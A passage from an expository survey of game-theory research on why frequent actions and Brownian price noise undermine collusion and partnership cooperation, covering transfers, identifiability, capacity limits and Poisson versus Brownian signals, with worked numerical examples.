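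A simplified calculation of the upper bound considers only small amounts of overproduction, which are harder to deter than a switch to 3/8, relative to the fall in price they cause. When each firm produces 1/4, the first bit of extra output raises a cheating firm's profit by 1/4 per unit. The whole increase to 3/8 raises it by only 1/8 per unit on average, because the extra output lowers the price of everything the firm sells.

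If each firm is supposed to produce q, a small increase earns 1 − 3q per unit. It raises the probability of punishment by φ(z)√Δ/σ per unit. When the threat is just strong enough to deter it,

1 − 3q = vφ(z)√Δ/[σ(e^(rΔ) − 1)],

and the average profit is

v = q(1 − 2q) − (1 − 3q) · (σ/√Δ) · Φ(z)/φ(z).

The first term is the profit while both firms comply. The second is the loss from false alarms, which again equals the temptation to cheat times the number of false alarms per unit of deterrence. As Δ shrinks, σ/√Δ grows without limit, while Φ(z)/φ(z) falls only very slowly.

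The table gives the highest v that any q can achieve, the output at which the firms achieve it, and the profit they would earn if they insisted on the monopoly split. (Own calculation, with a threat of zero profit for ever.)

| Firms can change output | Upper bound on each firm's profit | Each firm's output at that bound | Bound if each firm produces 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.123 | 0.26 | 0.123 |
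| Once a month | 0.119 | 0.27 | 0.118 |
| 100 times a year | 0.113 | 0.31 | 0.105 |
| Once a day | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.089 |

Firms that set output once a year can keep up to about 84 percent of the gain from full collusion. That share falls to 55 percent with monthly decisions, 12 percent with 100 decisions a year, and practically nothing with daily decisions. As the time between decisions shrinks, the firms do best to collude less, because they are less tempted to cheat when the agreed output is higher. If they held output at 1/4 and decided daily, false alarms would reduce their profit well below what they could earn without any collusion.

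These figures are generous because real firms would find it hard to threaten each other with zero profit forever. If they can only threaten to return to static output, the same calculation gives at most 0.122 with yearly decisions and 0.117 with monthly ones. With 100 decisions a year, this threat supports no collusion.

When the market is less noisy, firms can change output more often before collusion fails, but it still fails once periods are short enough. If σ were 0.003, a tenth of the value in the example, the average price over a period a hundred times shorter would be as noisy as before. Firms could then change output 10,000 times a year, more than once an hour, and still earn up to about 0.114.

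Fudenberg and Levine proved a more general version of this point for one long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived opponents. In their model, cheating changes the total signal in a period by an amount proportional to Δ, while the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to Δ raised to some power. Brownian information corresponds to a power of 1/2. Cooperation disappears as Δ approaches zero for any power below 1, even when the noise fades so quickly that the signal becomes almost certain. The players can cooperate fully only at a power of 1, where the noise shrinks as fast as the effect of cheating. Like Sannikov and Skrzypacz, Fudenberg and Levine assume that cheating changes the signal's average but not the size of its fluctuations.

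As in the good-news example, the firms do not lack information overall. For a switch from 1/4 to 3/8, Sugaya and Wolitzky's ratio of detectability to discounting is about 174, however short the period is. Wolitzky notes that some cooperation is typically possible when this ratio stays constant as players act more often. Cooperation is not possible in this market because the price reflects only total output, so any punishment has to fall on all the firms together.

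### Prices with a memory

In the basic model, each period's price is independent of the last, and the average price becomes infinitely noisy as the period shrinks. Both features are unrealistic, and one might suspect that the second drives the result. Sannikov and Skrzypacz therefore study a market in which the price moves gradually towards a level that depends on total output. In one version,

next price = current price + aΔ[P(Q) − current price] + shock,

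where a sets the speed of adjustment and the variance of the shock is proportional to Δ. The noise in each period now shrinks to zero along with the period.

Collusion still fails. A firm that cheats for one period lowers the next price by an amount of order Δ, while the shock has a standard deviation of order √Δ. The effect of cheating relative to the noise is of order √Δ, as before, so a test strong enough to deter cheating again produces too many false alarms. Sannikov and Skrzypacz stress that the result depends on this rate, and that the variance going to infinity is not enough to produce it.

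Two simulated price paths illustrate the market, one for firms that produce the static output and one for firms that split the monopoly output. The paths are so far apart that anyone could tell from the price at any moment whether the firms were colluding. This does not help the firms, because each has to be deterred from overproducing in the current period, and a short burst of extra output hardly moves the price. If a firm overproduced for months, the price would eventually reveal it, but a plan to wait for that evidence would fail for the same reason as the plan to pool two months of prices.

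The benchmark for "no collusion" is slightly different here because today's output affects tomorrow's price, so even firms that don't try to collude take the current price into account. The natural benchmark is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's output depends only on the current price and not on how that price came about. Proposition 5 states that the best symmetric collusive profit converges to the profit of the best such equilibrium, whatever the current price is.

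The proof looks at the price at which collusion has its greatest advantage over that equilibrium. From there, any movement of the price can only reduce the advantage, so the firms would have to maintain it by restricting output in the current period. That again requires a test whose false alarms cost more than the restriction earns. (The paper gives this proof as a sketch and assumes that profits vary smoothly with the price.)

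The result for symmetric schemes also holds if each additional unit costs more to produce than the last. The firms must still produce less than the static output to gain anything, and each is still tempted to produce more.

### Partners who hide their effort

The same reasoning applies to partners who cannot see how hard the others work. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's version, two partners choose their effort in each period. Both observe their joint profit, which depends on the sum of their efforts plus normally distributed noise. Each partner receives a share of the profit but bears the full cost of their own effort, so each does less than would be best for the two together.

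Suppose expected profit equals total effort, the partners split it equally, and an effort of e costs a partner e²/2. Each partner gains half a unit of profit from an extra unit of effort, and so stops at an effort of 1/2, where the marginal cost is also 1/2. Each then earns 3/8, net of the cost of effort. If both made an effort of 1, each would earn 1/2, a third more. But a partner who is supposed to make an effort of 1 can gain by doing slightly less, because the reduction in effort cost is larger than his or her share of the lost profit.

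Low profit now plays the role of a low price. The partners can encourage effort by threatening to stop cooperating when profit falls below a cutoff, but they will sometimes have to carry out the threat when profit is low only because of bad luck. If they observe profit continuously and can adjust their effort quickly, the losses from these false alarms again cancel the whole gain from cooperation. In the limit, neither partner can earn more than 3/8, which is what each would earn without cooperating.

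For symmetric schemes, this requires expected profit to rise with total effort at a constant or decreasing rate, and each further unit of effort to cost at least as much as the last. If marginal costs also rise at a constant or increasing rate, the partners cannot do better by taking on unequal amounts of work or by paying each other according to the results.

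## Why can firms not punish only the cheat or pay one another?

If firms could replace price wars with transfers, such as fines paid to a rival, false alarms would cost them little. Each firm would sometimes pay without having cheated, but over the years it would receive about as much as it paid.

Transfers require evidence about who cheated. Public signals can provide it if, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by the other. Economists call this property identifiability. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended the folk theorem to noisy public signals, with identifiability as their central condition. Bernard and Frei (2016), in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*, showed that a similar theorem holds in principle under Brownian noise.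 Their players are patient, can act at every moment and see only a Brownian signal, which must again distinguish between their deviations.

The price of an identical good depends only on total output, so firms can't tell from it which of them cheated. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that, for this reason, no system of transfers between two firms can sustain collusion.

### Adding up the incentives

Suppose the firms are supposed to produce q₁ and q₂, which may differ, and let Q be the total. Let g(x) be the probability density of the average price x when both comply, and g′(x) the density when one of them produces ε too much. The density g′ is the same for both firms. Let v₁(x) and v₂(x) be the average profits they can expect from the next period on after a price of x. To deter both firms, a scheme must satisfy

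rΔ[(q₁ + ε)P(Q + ε) − q₁P(Q)] ≤ ∫ v₁(x)[g(x) − g′(x)] dx

rΔ[(q₂ + ε)P(Q + ε) − q₂P(Q)] ≤ ∫ v₂(x)[g(x) − g′(x)] dx.

The left-hand side is what a firm gains by overproducing for one period, and the right-hand side is what it loses in expected future profit because low prices become more likely. Adding the two lines and dividing by two gives

rΔ[(Q/2 + ε)P(Q + ε) − (Q/2)P(Q)] ≤ ∫ ½[v₁(x) + v₂(x)][g(x) − g′(x)] dx.

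This is the condition for a symmetric scheme in which each firm produces Q/2. It depends only on the average of the two firms' future profits. If a low price moves profit from firm 1 to firm 2, the average does not change, so the transfer adds nothing to the right-hand side. If the firms used only transfers, the right-hand side would be zero, but the left-hand side is positive for small ε whenever total output is below the static level. Some low prices must therefore reduce the firms' total profit by as much as they would in a symmetric scheme, and with short periods the false alarms again cost more than collusion earns. Proposition 2 of the 2007 paper states that as Δ approaches zero, the highest total profit in any scheme based on public information approaches twice the static profit.

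In the example market, a small increase in output earns firm 1 a profit of 1 − Q − q₁ per unit and firm 2 a profit of 1 − Q − q₂. These profits are the firms' temptations to cheat. They add up to 2 − 3Q, which depends on total output Q but not on how the firms divide it. At the monopoly output of 1/2, the sum is also 1/2. Transfers can shift temptation from one firm to the other, but the sum falls to zero only when total output is 2/3, as in the static equilibrium.

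The proof also covers periods of ordinary length. Firms cannot earn more in total under a scheme that treats them differently than under a symmetric one with the threat of zero profit forever. The upper bounds from the numerical example therefore apply to unequal schemes too.

### Contracts for money

Corollary 1 extends the result to firms that can sign binding contracts. This matters less for illegal cartels than for business partners, who can enforce such contracts in court. After a price of x, firm 1 pays t₁(x) and firm 2 pays t₂(x), where a negative payment is a receipt. In the two conditions, v₁ becomes v₁ − t₁ and v₂ becomes v₂ − t₂. If each firm receives whatever the other pays, t₁ + t₂ = 0, so the payments cancel when the conditions are added.

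For example, suppose firm 1 pays firm 2 a quarter of any amount by which the price falls short of 1/2, and receives a quarter of any excess. When both produce 1/4, this removes firm 1's temptation to produce more, because an extra unit earns it 1/4 before the transfer and costs it 1/4 in payments to firm 2. But it doubles firm 2's temptation to 1/2, because firm 2 now also receives a payment when the price falls. If the firms respond to these incentives, firm 1 cuts its output to 1/12 and firm 2 raises its output to 7/12. Total output is then 2/3 and the price is 1/3, the same as without the contract.

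Without identifiability, firms can enforce collusion only through price wars. These can still support almost full collusion when the period length is fixed and the firms are very patient, because the firms can start them only after extremely low prices. Short periods make price wars too costly. Sannikov and Skrzypacz later proved in general that when players act frequently, Brownian information can provide incentives only through transfers.

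### Taking turns as monopolist

The firms could try to avoid price wars by taking turns. One produces the monopoly output of 1/2 while the other produces nothing, and later they swap. The active firm has no immediate reason to change its output, since 1/2 is its most profitable choice. Only the idle firm is tempted to cheat, because it could produce 1/4 and earn 1/16. The firms might agree that whenever the price falls below some cutoff, the current monopolist keeps its role for longer. This would punish the idle firm for entering and leave total profit unchanged.

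According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, the scheme fails because the monopolist can extend its own turn by overproducing and driving the price down. Suppose, for simplicity, that each extra unit of output shifts future profit worth τ from the idle firm to the monopolist. If τ is 1/2, the idle firm gains nothing by entering at the monopoly price, but the monopolist expands its output to 3/4. Because the idle firm has less reason to enter when the price is lower, the firms could choose a smaller τ. The smallest value that keeps the idle firm out is 1/3, at which the monopolist produces 2/3. If τ is any smaller, both firms produce, and their total output is still 2/3. Taking turns therefore changes who produces the static output but does not reduce it.

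### Paying a third party

Payments to an outsider do not cancel out, because neither firm receives what the other pays. Suppose each firm signs a contract to pay a large sum T to a third party whenever the average price falls below a cutoff. Both firms then want to keep the price up. The payments burn value, as a price war does, but T can exceed everything the firms could ever earn from the market.

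If there is no limit on T, the firms can come as close as they like to the full monopoly profit, however short the period. They set the cutoff so low that the price almost never falls to it when firms comply, and make the payment large enough to still deter cheating. With the cutoff z standard deviations from the expected price, the expected payment per unit of deterrence is proportional to Φ(z)/φ(z), which falls to zero as the cutoff moves further down. Firms cannot rely on such low cutoffs when the punishment is a price war, because a price war can take away no more than their future profit.

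The sums, however, are absurdly large. In the example market with daily decisions and outputs of 1/4 each, collusion could not even match the static profit unless the cutoff were about ten standard deviations below the expected price and each firm pledged more than 10²⁰ times its yearly profit.

Any limit on the payments restores the impossibility result. For a given period length Δ, bounded payments can help somewhat, since they allow a harsher threat than zero profit. But the false-alarm argument applies to any bounded threat, so the benefit disappears as Δ shrinks. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that collusion also disappears if the firms start with finite wealth and can never pay more than they own.

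### When one firm cannot produce more

The argument from adding up the incentives assumes that both firms could overproduce, but a capacity limit can prevent one of them from doing so. Suppose each firm's capacity is exactly 1/2, the monopoly output, and the firms alternate between producing 1/2 and producing nothing. After each period, the active firm pays the idle one 1/2 times the realized price, which is the active firm's entire revenue if it has complied.

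If the idle firm secretly produces q, the expected price falls to 1/2 − q. The firm earns q(1/2 − q) from its own sales and receives (1/2)(1/2 − q) from its rival, for a total of 1/4 − q², so it does best to produce nothing. If the active firm complies, it expects to keep nothing in that period. If it produces less than 1/2, the price rises and it owes more than it earns. Producing more would be profitable, since at an output of 3/4 it would earn 3/16 and owe only 1/8, but it lacks the capacity. Each firm collects the whole monopoly profit every other period, so collusion is complete and requires no price wars.

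The capacity limit works because it makes a low price evidence about who cheated. The active firm cannot have overproduced, so either demand was weak or the idle firm produced something. *Mediated partnerships* (2010) gives the general requirement that profitable deviations be attributable, meaning that somebody can be statistically identified as innocent. The innocent party can then collect the penalty payment without gaining a reason to cause it.

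The firms can enforce these payments without a court by capping the effect of extreme prices at ten standard deviations, raising the payments slightly within that range, and threatening to return to static output forever if anyone refuses to pay. With daily decisions in the example market, the largest payment would be around 0.009, while a firm would lose about 0.14 in discounted profit if collusion ended.

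The firms do need to pay in money, though, because Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that promises of longer turns as monopolist are not enough when periods are short, even with the capacity limit. A firm that cheats for one period gains an amount of order Δ but shifts the distribution of prices by only about order √Δ, so the transfer that deters it must be of order √Δ. The differences in future profit that the firms can credibly promise each other shrink much faster than √Δ as periods get shorter. This is unusual, because in many repeated games patient players can use promises about the future almost as well as cash.

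A capacity limit is an extreme case of rising production costs. With costs c(q), the sum of the temptations is

P′(Q)Q + 2P(Q) − c′(q₁) − c′(q₂).

If marginal cost rises at a constant or decreasing rate, splitting a given output unequally cannot reduce this sum, and Proposition 4 of the paper rules out collusion in the limit even with transfers. If marginal cost rises at an increasing rate, an unequal split reduces the sum, and collusion may become possible.

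Capacity also matters when firms choose their output at random, a case outside Proposition 2. If both firms always have room to expand, an extra unit from one still looks the same as an extra unit from the other. But if each sometimes produces at full capacity, it may become possible to tell their deviations apart. Sannikov and Skrzypacz say that balanced money transfers might then support collusion, but they do not work out such a scheme.

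### Products that differ

Firms that sell different products may have a separate signal for each product. Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider two signals, each with its own Brownian noise. If the firms' outputs are q₁ and q₂, the average of the first signal moves with aq₁ + (1 − a)q₂ and the average of the second moves with aq₂ + (1 − a)q₁. Each signal reflects one firm's output when a is 1, and only total output when a is 1/2, as in the market for identical goods.

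An extra unit from firm 1 raises the difference between the first and second signals by 2a − 1, and an extra unit from firm 2 lowers it by the same amount. The firms can therefore deter cheating by either firm by shifting future profit to the one with the lower signal. But if a is 0.55, an extra unit changes the difference by only 0.1, so future profits must respond to it ten times as strongly as they would if a were 1.

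When firms respond strongly to signals, noise causes large swings in each firm's share of future profit, and very unequal shares are harder to combine with a high total profit. Sannikov and Skrzypacz therefore conjecture, without proof, that at any fixed discount rate, collusion with short periods shrinks towards the static outcome as a approaches 1/2. They also expect symmetric schemes to fail in the limit for every a. If they are right, firms could make collusion easier by differentiating their products, but a slight difference would not help much.

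### When sales are public and prices are secret

In many markets, firms negotiate prices privately with each customer, and a cartel monitors how much each member sells. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) model this situation in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*. In their model, a fixed number of customers each buy one unit per period. Each firm sets its price in secret, but its sales become public. Random differences between customers affect whom they buy from, and a small price cut slightly raises a firm's chance of winning a customer.

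Starting a price war whenever market shares become too uneven does little to deter a small price cut, because the cut makes the cheat more likely to take a large share but its rival less likely. Suppose two firms compete for ten customers, who each choose at random, and a price war starts when either firm sells to more than 70 percent of them. At equal prices, each firm has a 5.5 percent chance of exceeding that share. If one firm cuts its price just enough to win each customer with a probability of 51 percent, its own chance rises to 6.2 percent and its rival's falls to 4.8 percent. The total risk of a price war rises only from 10.9 to 11.0 percent.

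The two effects cancel exactly for very small price cuts, so these cuts do not change a firm's expected future profit. Each firm therefore sets the price that maximizes its current profit. Harrington and Skrzypacz conclude that symmetric punishments cannot support any collusion here, however patient the firms are. Payments to outsiders would not change this, because a punishment cannot work unless small price cuts make it more likely.

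The result requires demand to respond smoothly to prices. If every buyer switches to the cheapest seller, a tiny price cut captures the whole market, and patient firms can collude by starting a price war whenever one of them makes every sale. With two firms and ten customers who choose at random when prices are equal, this would happen by chance in only one period in 512. The failure of symmetric punishment also depends on how total demand responds to prices. If it responds only slightly, collusive prices stay close to competitive ones, but Harrington and Skrzypacz leave open how much firms could achieve when it responds more.

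Transfers between firms can sustain collusion in this market. Suppose each firm pays z for every unit it sells, and the money goes to its rivals. If there are two firms, and one sells seven units while the other sells three, the first makes a net payment of 4z. Winning a customer from the rival costs a firm 2z, because it pays z and no longer receives the z that its rival would have paid. Both firms therefore set prices as if production cost 2z more per unit. The payments stay within the cartel, so the firms together keep all the extra revenue from higher prices as profit. Firms that are patient enough will make these payments to keep colluding. Harrington and Skrzypacz find that the price in their model can be arbitrarily high, though they attribute this to the unrealistic assumption that customers buy the same amount at any price.

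Public sales figures provide information about who undercut that the price of identical goods does not. A firm that undercuts sells more and its rival sells less, so a payment from the firm that sold more to the firm that sold less deters both from undercutting.

Cartels can make these payments discreetly by having a firm that has sold too much buy from one that has sold too little at an inflated price. The firms must first learn each other's sales, which are given in the model. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) note that in the cartel for lysine, an animal-feed additive, neither prices nor individual firms' sales were public, so firms needed another way to learn sales before comparing them with quotas.

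## Which kinds of information can still support cooperation when actions are frequent?

The 2007 result covers a market in which all news is Brownian and reflects only total output. In their 2010 paper, Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied any two-player game with finitely many actions in which players can change their actions every Δ and see a mixture of Brownian and Poisson information. They found that as Δ shrinks, Poisson information can still support both transfers and value burning, but Brownian information can support only transfers. Cooperation is therefore still possible in many games when actions are frequent, though it is often only partial.

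### What players can do with each kind of news

As in the market with two firms, players need deterrence of order Δ in each period. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that when periods are short, players lose almost nothing by restricting themselves in four ways:

1. They use Brownian information only for transfers, because value burning would cause too many false alarms.
2. They ignore coincidences of several sudden events in one period, which are too rare to matter.
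3. They respond to sudden events and to Brownian news separately. Partners could punish a breakdown more severely if revenue was also low in that period. But a breakdown has a probability of order Δ, and cheating shifts the distribution of one period's revenue only by order √Δ, so this refinement adds deterrence of order Δ^1.5.
4. They make transfers proportional to the amount by which the Brownian signal differs from its expected value.

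Transfers should be proportional because of the shape of the region of payoffs that the players can reach in equilibrium. With one player's payoff on each axis, this region usually has a curved edge. A transfer moves the players along a straight line that touches the edge. Because the edge curves away from the line, a transfer of size x also reduces their total payoff by about κx²/2, where κ measures the curvature. This loss is quadratic, so one large transfer reduces the total payoff more than many small ones of the same total size. The players therefore lose the least for a given amount of deterrence when the transfer grows in proportion to the evidence. Over a short period, the evidence is nearly proportional to the signal, except for extreme signals that are too rare to matter.

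### The payoffs within reach

Sannikov and Skrzypacz use these restrictions to construct a set M that bounds the payoffs the players can achieve. For every pair of weights N = (N₁, N₂) on the two players' payoffs, they calculate a limit on the weighted sum. On a graph of the payoffs, each limit is a straight line. The weights determine its angle, and the limit determines its distance from the origin. With equal weights, the line limits the sum of the payoffs. With all the weight on player 1, it limits what player 1 can earn. M consists of the payoff pairs that satisfy all of these limits.

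A linear programme determines the position of each line. It chooses the players' actions a, a number β that says how strongly future payoffs respond to Brownian news, and a jump d(y) in the two players' future payoffs after each type y of sudden event. The aim is to maximize

D(N) = [g(a) + Σ λ(y|a)d(y)] · N,

where g(a) contains the players' expected payoffs, λ(y|a) is the rate at which events of type y arrive, and multiplying by N takes the weighted sum. The jumps must satisfy d(y) · N ≤ 0, so they can lower the weighted sum but not raise it. The second term is therefore the expected amount of value burning. In addition, neither player may gain from switching to another action. If a′ stands for the actions after player i switches, this requires

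gᵢ(a) − gᵢ(a′) + βTᵢ[μ(a) − μ(a′)] + Σ dᵢ(y)[λ(y|a) − λ(y|a′)] ≥ 0,

where μ is the average of the Brownian signal and T = (T₁, T₂) is the direction of the line. When the weights are equal, T₁ = −T₂, so Brownian news can reward one player only at the other's expense.

Brownian news can move payoffs only along the line because it constantly fluctuates in both directions. If low signals moved the players' future payoffs inward, high signals would have to move them outward, beyond what is possible. Sudden events avoid this problem because payoffs can jump inward when one occurs and recover gradually otherwise.

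Theorem 1 shows that, for any discount rate r and any distance ε, no equilibrium yields payoffs more than ε outside M once the period length Δ is short enough. The theorem covers equilibria in which players do not randomize their actions. Theorem 2 is a partial converse. In almost all games, players can attain every point in any given smooth convex set strictly inside M once r and Δ are both small enough. Impatient players cannot reach all of M, because the loss from curvature when they make transfers is proportional to r and is substantial when r is large.

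The converse has exceptions when an incentive constraint holds with equality. In an example from Sannikov and Skrzypacz, two partners each choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Each earns twice their combined effort minus the square of their own. M allows a total payoff of 7, but the theorem guarantees only 6, which the partners already earn in the static equilibrium. Almost any small change in the payoffs removes such exceptions.

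### One partnership, three businesses

A simple partnership shows how much cooperation depends on the type of news. Each of two partners either works or shirks. If both work, each earns 2 per year. If only one works, that partner earns −1 and the other earns 4. If both shirk, which is the static equilibrium, each earns 0. These payoffs arise because work costs a partner 5 and raises each partner's share of revenue by 4 if the other partner shirks, or by 3 if the other works. Sannikov and Skrzypacz compare three businesses with these same expected payoffs but different types of news.

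When there are many small customers, revenue arrives as a continuous noisy stream, so all news is Brownian. If both partners work, each is tempted to shirk, which saves 5 and costs 3 in revenue. Removing this temptation would require each partner's future payoff to rise by at least 2/3 for every extra unit of revenue share. Transfers cannot achieve this, because whatever one partner gains the other loses. The partners therefore cannot reach the efficient outcome, in which each earns 2.

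The partners can still arrange to work one at a time. A partner who works alone gives up 5 and gets back 4, so a transfer of 1/4 per unit of revenue is enough. This transfer gives the other partner a reason to want low revenue, but that partner is already shirking and cannot do any less. A capacity limit helped the two firms in the same way. The total payoff is 3 when one partner works, and patient partners can come close to 1.5 each by taking turns. High revenue makes the worker's turn to shirk come sooner.

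Some cooperation survives in the partnership even though the information is Brownian and both partners' effort affects the same revenue figure. Each partner either makes an effort or doesn't, so it is possible to give one partner incentives without changing the other's behavior. In the market with two firms, cooperation collapses completely because each firm can always produce a little more.

Solving the programme for every pair of weights shows that M is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2.18, 0.82) and (0.82, 2.18). With a fixed period length, very patient partners could each get close to 2 through value burning, but this is impossible when periods are short, as it is for the two firms.

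If the business instead has a few large clients, revenue arrives in separate payments of 2, which the partners share. These come eight times a year on average if both partners work, five times if one works and once if neither does. Each payment is therefore good news, meaning evidence of effort, which a symmetric scheme cannot use when periods are short. An asymmetric scheme can use each payment to shift future payoff from the partner who shirks to the one who works. The partners can then reach a total of 3, as in the business with many small customers.

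Good news also makes more unequal divisions possible. The corners of the triangle move out to about (2.90, 0.10) and (0.10, 2.90). Suppose partner 1 shirks and is meant to earn nearly everything. Partner 2 must gain at least 1/4 from each payment to be willing to work. With Brownian news, future payoffs have to move along the edge of the set, and near this corner the edge is so flat that a gain of 1/4 for partner 2 would come with a much larger gain for partner 1, who would then want to work too. After a sudden payment, the two payoffs can jump away from the edge, so partner 2 gains 1/4 and partner 1 gains only 2/3, which is just too little to make partner 1 prefer working. This counts as value burning because it lowers the weighted sum that the programme maximizes, even though both partners are better off after the jump.

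**A long-term contract.** The partners receive a steady revenue of 14.5 a year, interrupted by sudden losses of 2 from repairs or complaints. Losses occur at a rate of 0.25 a year if both work, 3.25 if one shirks and 7.25 if both do. When both are supposed to work, a partner who shirks gains 2 a year but causes three more losses a year. Reducing each partner's discounted future payoff by 2/3 after every loss is just enough to deter shirking. Because some losses occur even when both work, these penalties lower each partner's payoff by 0.25 × 2/3 = 1/6 a year, to 11/6, or about 1.83.

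With a discount rate of 10 percent, cooperation on these terms is worth about 18.3 to each partner in total. If the partners end cooperation with a probability of 3.6 percent after each loss, every loss lowers each partner's expected payoff by 2/3 of a unit. Losses are rare when both work, so cooperation would last 110 years on average.

The table shows the highest total payoff the partners can approach when they act frequently. If both could commit to working, the total would be 4.

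| Business | News | Symmetric schemes | All schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small customers | Brownian | 0 | 3 |
| A few large clients | Sudden good news | 0 | 3 |
| A long-term contract | Sudden bad news | 3.67 | 3.67 |

### Sudden events that reveal little

All news arrives in separate pieces if one looks closely enough. A price moves trade by trade, and many small sales can look like a continuous stream. Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue informally that the choice to model such news as Poisson or Brownian typically does not decide whether cooperation is possible. In their view, sudden events that arrive often and individually reveal little affect incentives in much the same way as Brownian news, even if periods are so short that two events almost never fall in the same one.

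The long-term contract illustrates this. Suppose the partners also suffer losses that have nothing to do with their effort, and a higher steady revenue makes up for them. Shirking still adds three losses a year, so the partners must burn 2/3 after each loss, but they now do so more often when both work. If they suffer 0.75 losses a year despite working, each is left with 1.5, which they could also get by taking turns. If they suffer three losses a year, each is left with nothing, even though a partner who shirks still doubles the rate of losses. At higher rates, value burning is useless, as it is with Brownian news.

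Transfers also come to resemble those in the Brownian case. When each event is weak evidence, the transfer after it should be small and similar in size to the next one, so the total is roughly proportional to the number of events.

### When cheating makes the signal more erratic

The 2010 paper assumes that cheating can shift the average of a Brownian signal but not its volatility, meaning the size of its fluctuations. In their 2007 paper, Fudenberg and Levine describe constant volatility as a knife-edge case because even a small effect of cheating on volatility can change the result, at least when the long-lived player in their model can only comply or cheat.

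Over a short period, noise hides a shift in a signal's average, but a 10 percent rise in its standard deviation makes it 10 percent more erratic over a second as well as over a year. Suppose cheating causes such a rise, and players start a punishment whenever the signal for a period is more than four standard deviations above or below its expected value. A punishment is then 4.4 times as likely under cheating as under compliance, and about 25 times as likely if the cutoff is six standard deviations. If cooperation and the gain from cheating are each worth 1, raising the cutoff from four to six reduces the loss from false alarms from 0.30 to 0.04.

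These ratios stay almost the same as periods get shorter. The players test more often, but each test has to deter a shorter spell of cheating, so the punishment can be milder. Fudenberg and Levine prove that at any discount rate, players who act frequently enough can come arbitrarily close to full cooperation by choosing a high enough cutoff. The result holds even though the signal is Brownian and the only punishment is to destroy value.

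Cheating that makes the signal less erratic is harder to deter. Players then have to punish signals close to the expected value, which are also common under compliance, and the best they can do is to punish only a very narrow band of them. The probability of a signal in that band is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so cheating that halves the standard deviation doubles the probability of punishment. With the payoffs above, players can cooperate only if cheating cuts the standard deviation by more than half, and even then they cannot approach full cooperation, however patient they are.

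In these calculations, players see only where the signal stands at the end of each period. If they could follow its whole path, they could measure volatility much more accurately. Dividing an hour into 10,000 pieces and comparing the movements gives the standard deviation to within about 0.7 percent, and smaller pieces give a better estimate. If cheating changed the volatility, players would then detect it almost immediately, which is why Sannikov and Skrzypacz exclude this possibility from their model of gradual information.

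### What the noise consists of

A Brownian signal usually represents the total of many small events, such as individual sales. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) model these events directly in *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals*. Players see only the total for each period, and both the events and the periods become more and more frequent.

If each event has two outcomes, such as a sale or no sale, cooperation disappears in the limit as events become more frequent, as in the Brownian model with constant volatility. With n events a year, each must move the signal by about 1/√n for the yearly total to have a stable variance. Cheating can then change the probability of a sale only by about 1/√n, because a larger change would shift the yearly total without limit as n grows. Such a small change affects the average but leaves the volatility the same.

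With a third possible outcome, this link no longer holds. In an example by Fudenberg and Levine, each event is no sale, a single sale or a double sale. The probabilities are about 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8 under compliance, and about 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 under cheating. Average sales are the same, but cheating doubles the variance. If players act after every event, they can punish whenever there is no sale or a double sale, which is twice as likely under cheating. If they act after every two events, they can punish only when both are no sale or both are double sales, which is four times as likely under cheating. With three events, they can punish outcomes that are eight times as likely. When cooperation and the gain from cheating are each worth 1, the players keep none of the value of cooperation if they act after every event, 67 percent if they act after every two, and 86 percent if they act after every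 three. As they combine more events, they approach full cooperation.

Combining events can also destroy cooperation. Suppose each event moves the signal up, down or not at all, and the signal stays still 1 percent of the time under compliance and 11 percent of the time under cheating. Players who see each event can punish when the signal stays still, and they keep 90 percent of the value of cooperation. If they see only the total of very many events, cheating lowers the standard deviation of that total by about 5 percent, which is far too small a change to support cooperation.

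Two markets can therefore look identical in a Brownian model even though frequent action ruins cooperation in only one of them. Fudenberg and Levine construct a sequence of games in which the difference in volatility vanishes slowly enough for players to approach full cooperation, but the limiting Brownian model has constant volatility and allows no cooperation. They conclude that whether the Brownian model describes players who act often is an empirical question, unless the underlying events have only two outcomes. The answer also depends on how detailed the players' data are. For example, firms may learn a competitor's revenue from its annual report, but they generally don't see its individual sales.

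In *Repeated games with asynchronous monitoring of an imperfect signal*, Fudenberg and Olszewski (2011) let players observe the signal at slightly different times. This can change the limits for Brownian signals but not those for sudden events.

### When signals show who cheated

The partners with many small customers could do better if each had separate accounts and both could see the revenue from each set. They could then shift payoffs from the partner whose accounts did worse to the one whose accounts did better. Both would have a reason to work, and the only loss would come from the curvature involved in transfers, which is small for patient players. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that if the signals satisfy identifiability and also distinguish between each player's own possible deviations, M contains every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what they could secure alone.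 Patient partners with separate accounts could therefore earn close to 2 each, even with purely Brownian news and very short periods.

The continuous-time folk theorem of Bernard and Frei holds for any number of players. It requires that, for every pair of players, there is at least one combination of actions at which the signal distinguishes a deviation by one from a deviation by the other. It also needs a condition that the discrete-time version does not. At each player's best outcome, either the signal must distinguish between any two players' deviations, or that player must have only one best action. Near this outcome, the player can take only a small part in transfers. In continuous time, future payoffs must follow the curved edge of the payoff set exactly, and without the extra condition, the transfers needed to keep them there could become arbitrarily large.

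Bernard and Frei also show that the payoffs players can reach in their model depend only on the strength of the signal relative to the noise, divided by √r, where r is the discount rate. Cutting the discount rate to a quarter therefore has the same effect as halving the noise. Players can benefit from the lower rate by carrying out the same plan at a quarter of the speed.

When players are not especially patient, transfers based on Brownian news also reduce efficiency, because noise keeps moving future payoffs back and forth along the curved edge of the set of achievable payoffs. Bernard (2024), in *Continuous-Time Games with Imperfect and Abrupt Information*, calculates what two players can achieve at a given discount rate when they receive both Brownian news and news of sudden events. The best equilibria balance the loss from noise against the value that players destroy after sudden events.

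## How do fixed decisions and slower reports restore collusion?

Two firms that sell the same good, see only its price and can adjust output at any moment cannot collude, even with transfers. They can collude if something prevents them from reacting for a while, which requires either that their output stay fixed or that information about it arrive late or in batches. A promise to wait is not enough, because each firm would react to the prices it had already seen.

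### Choosing how long to be bound

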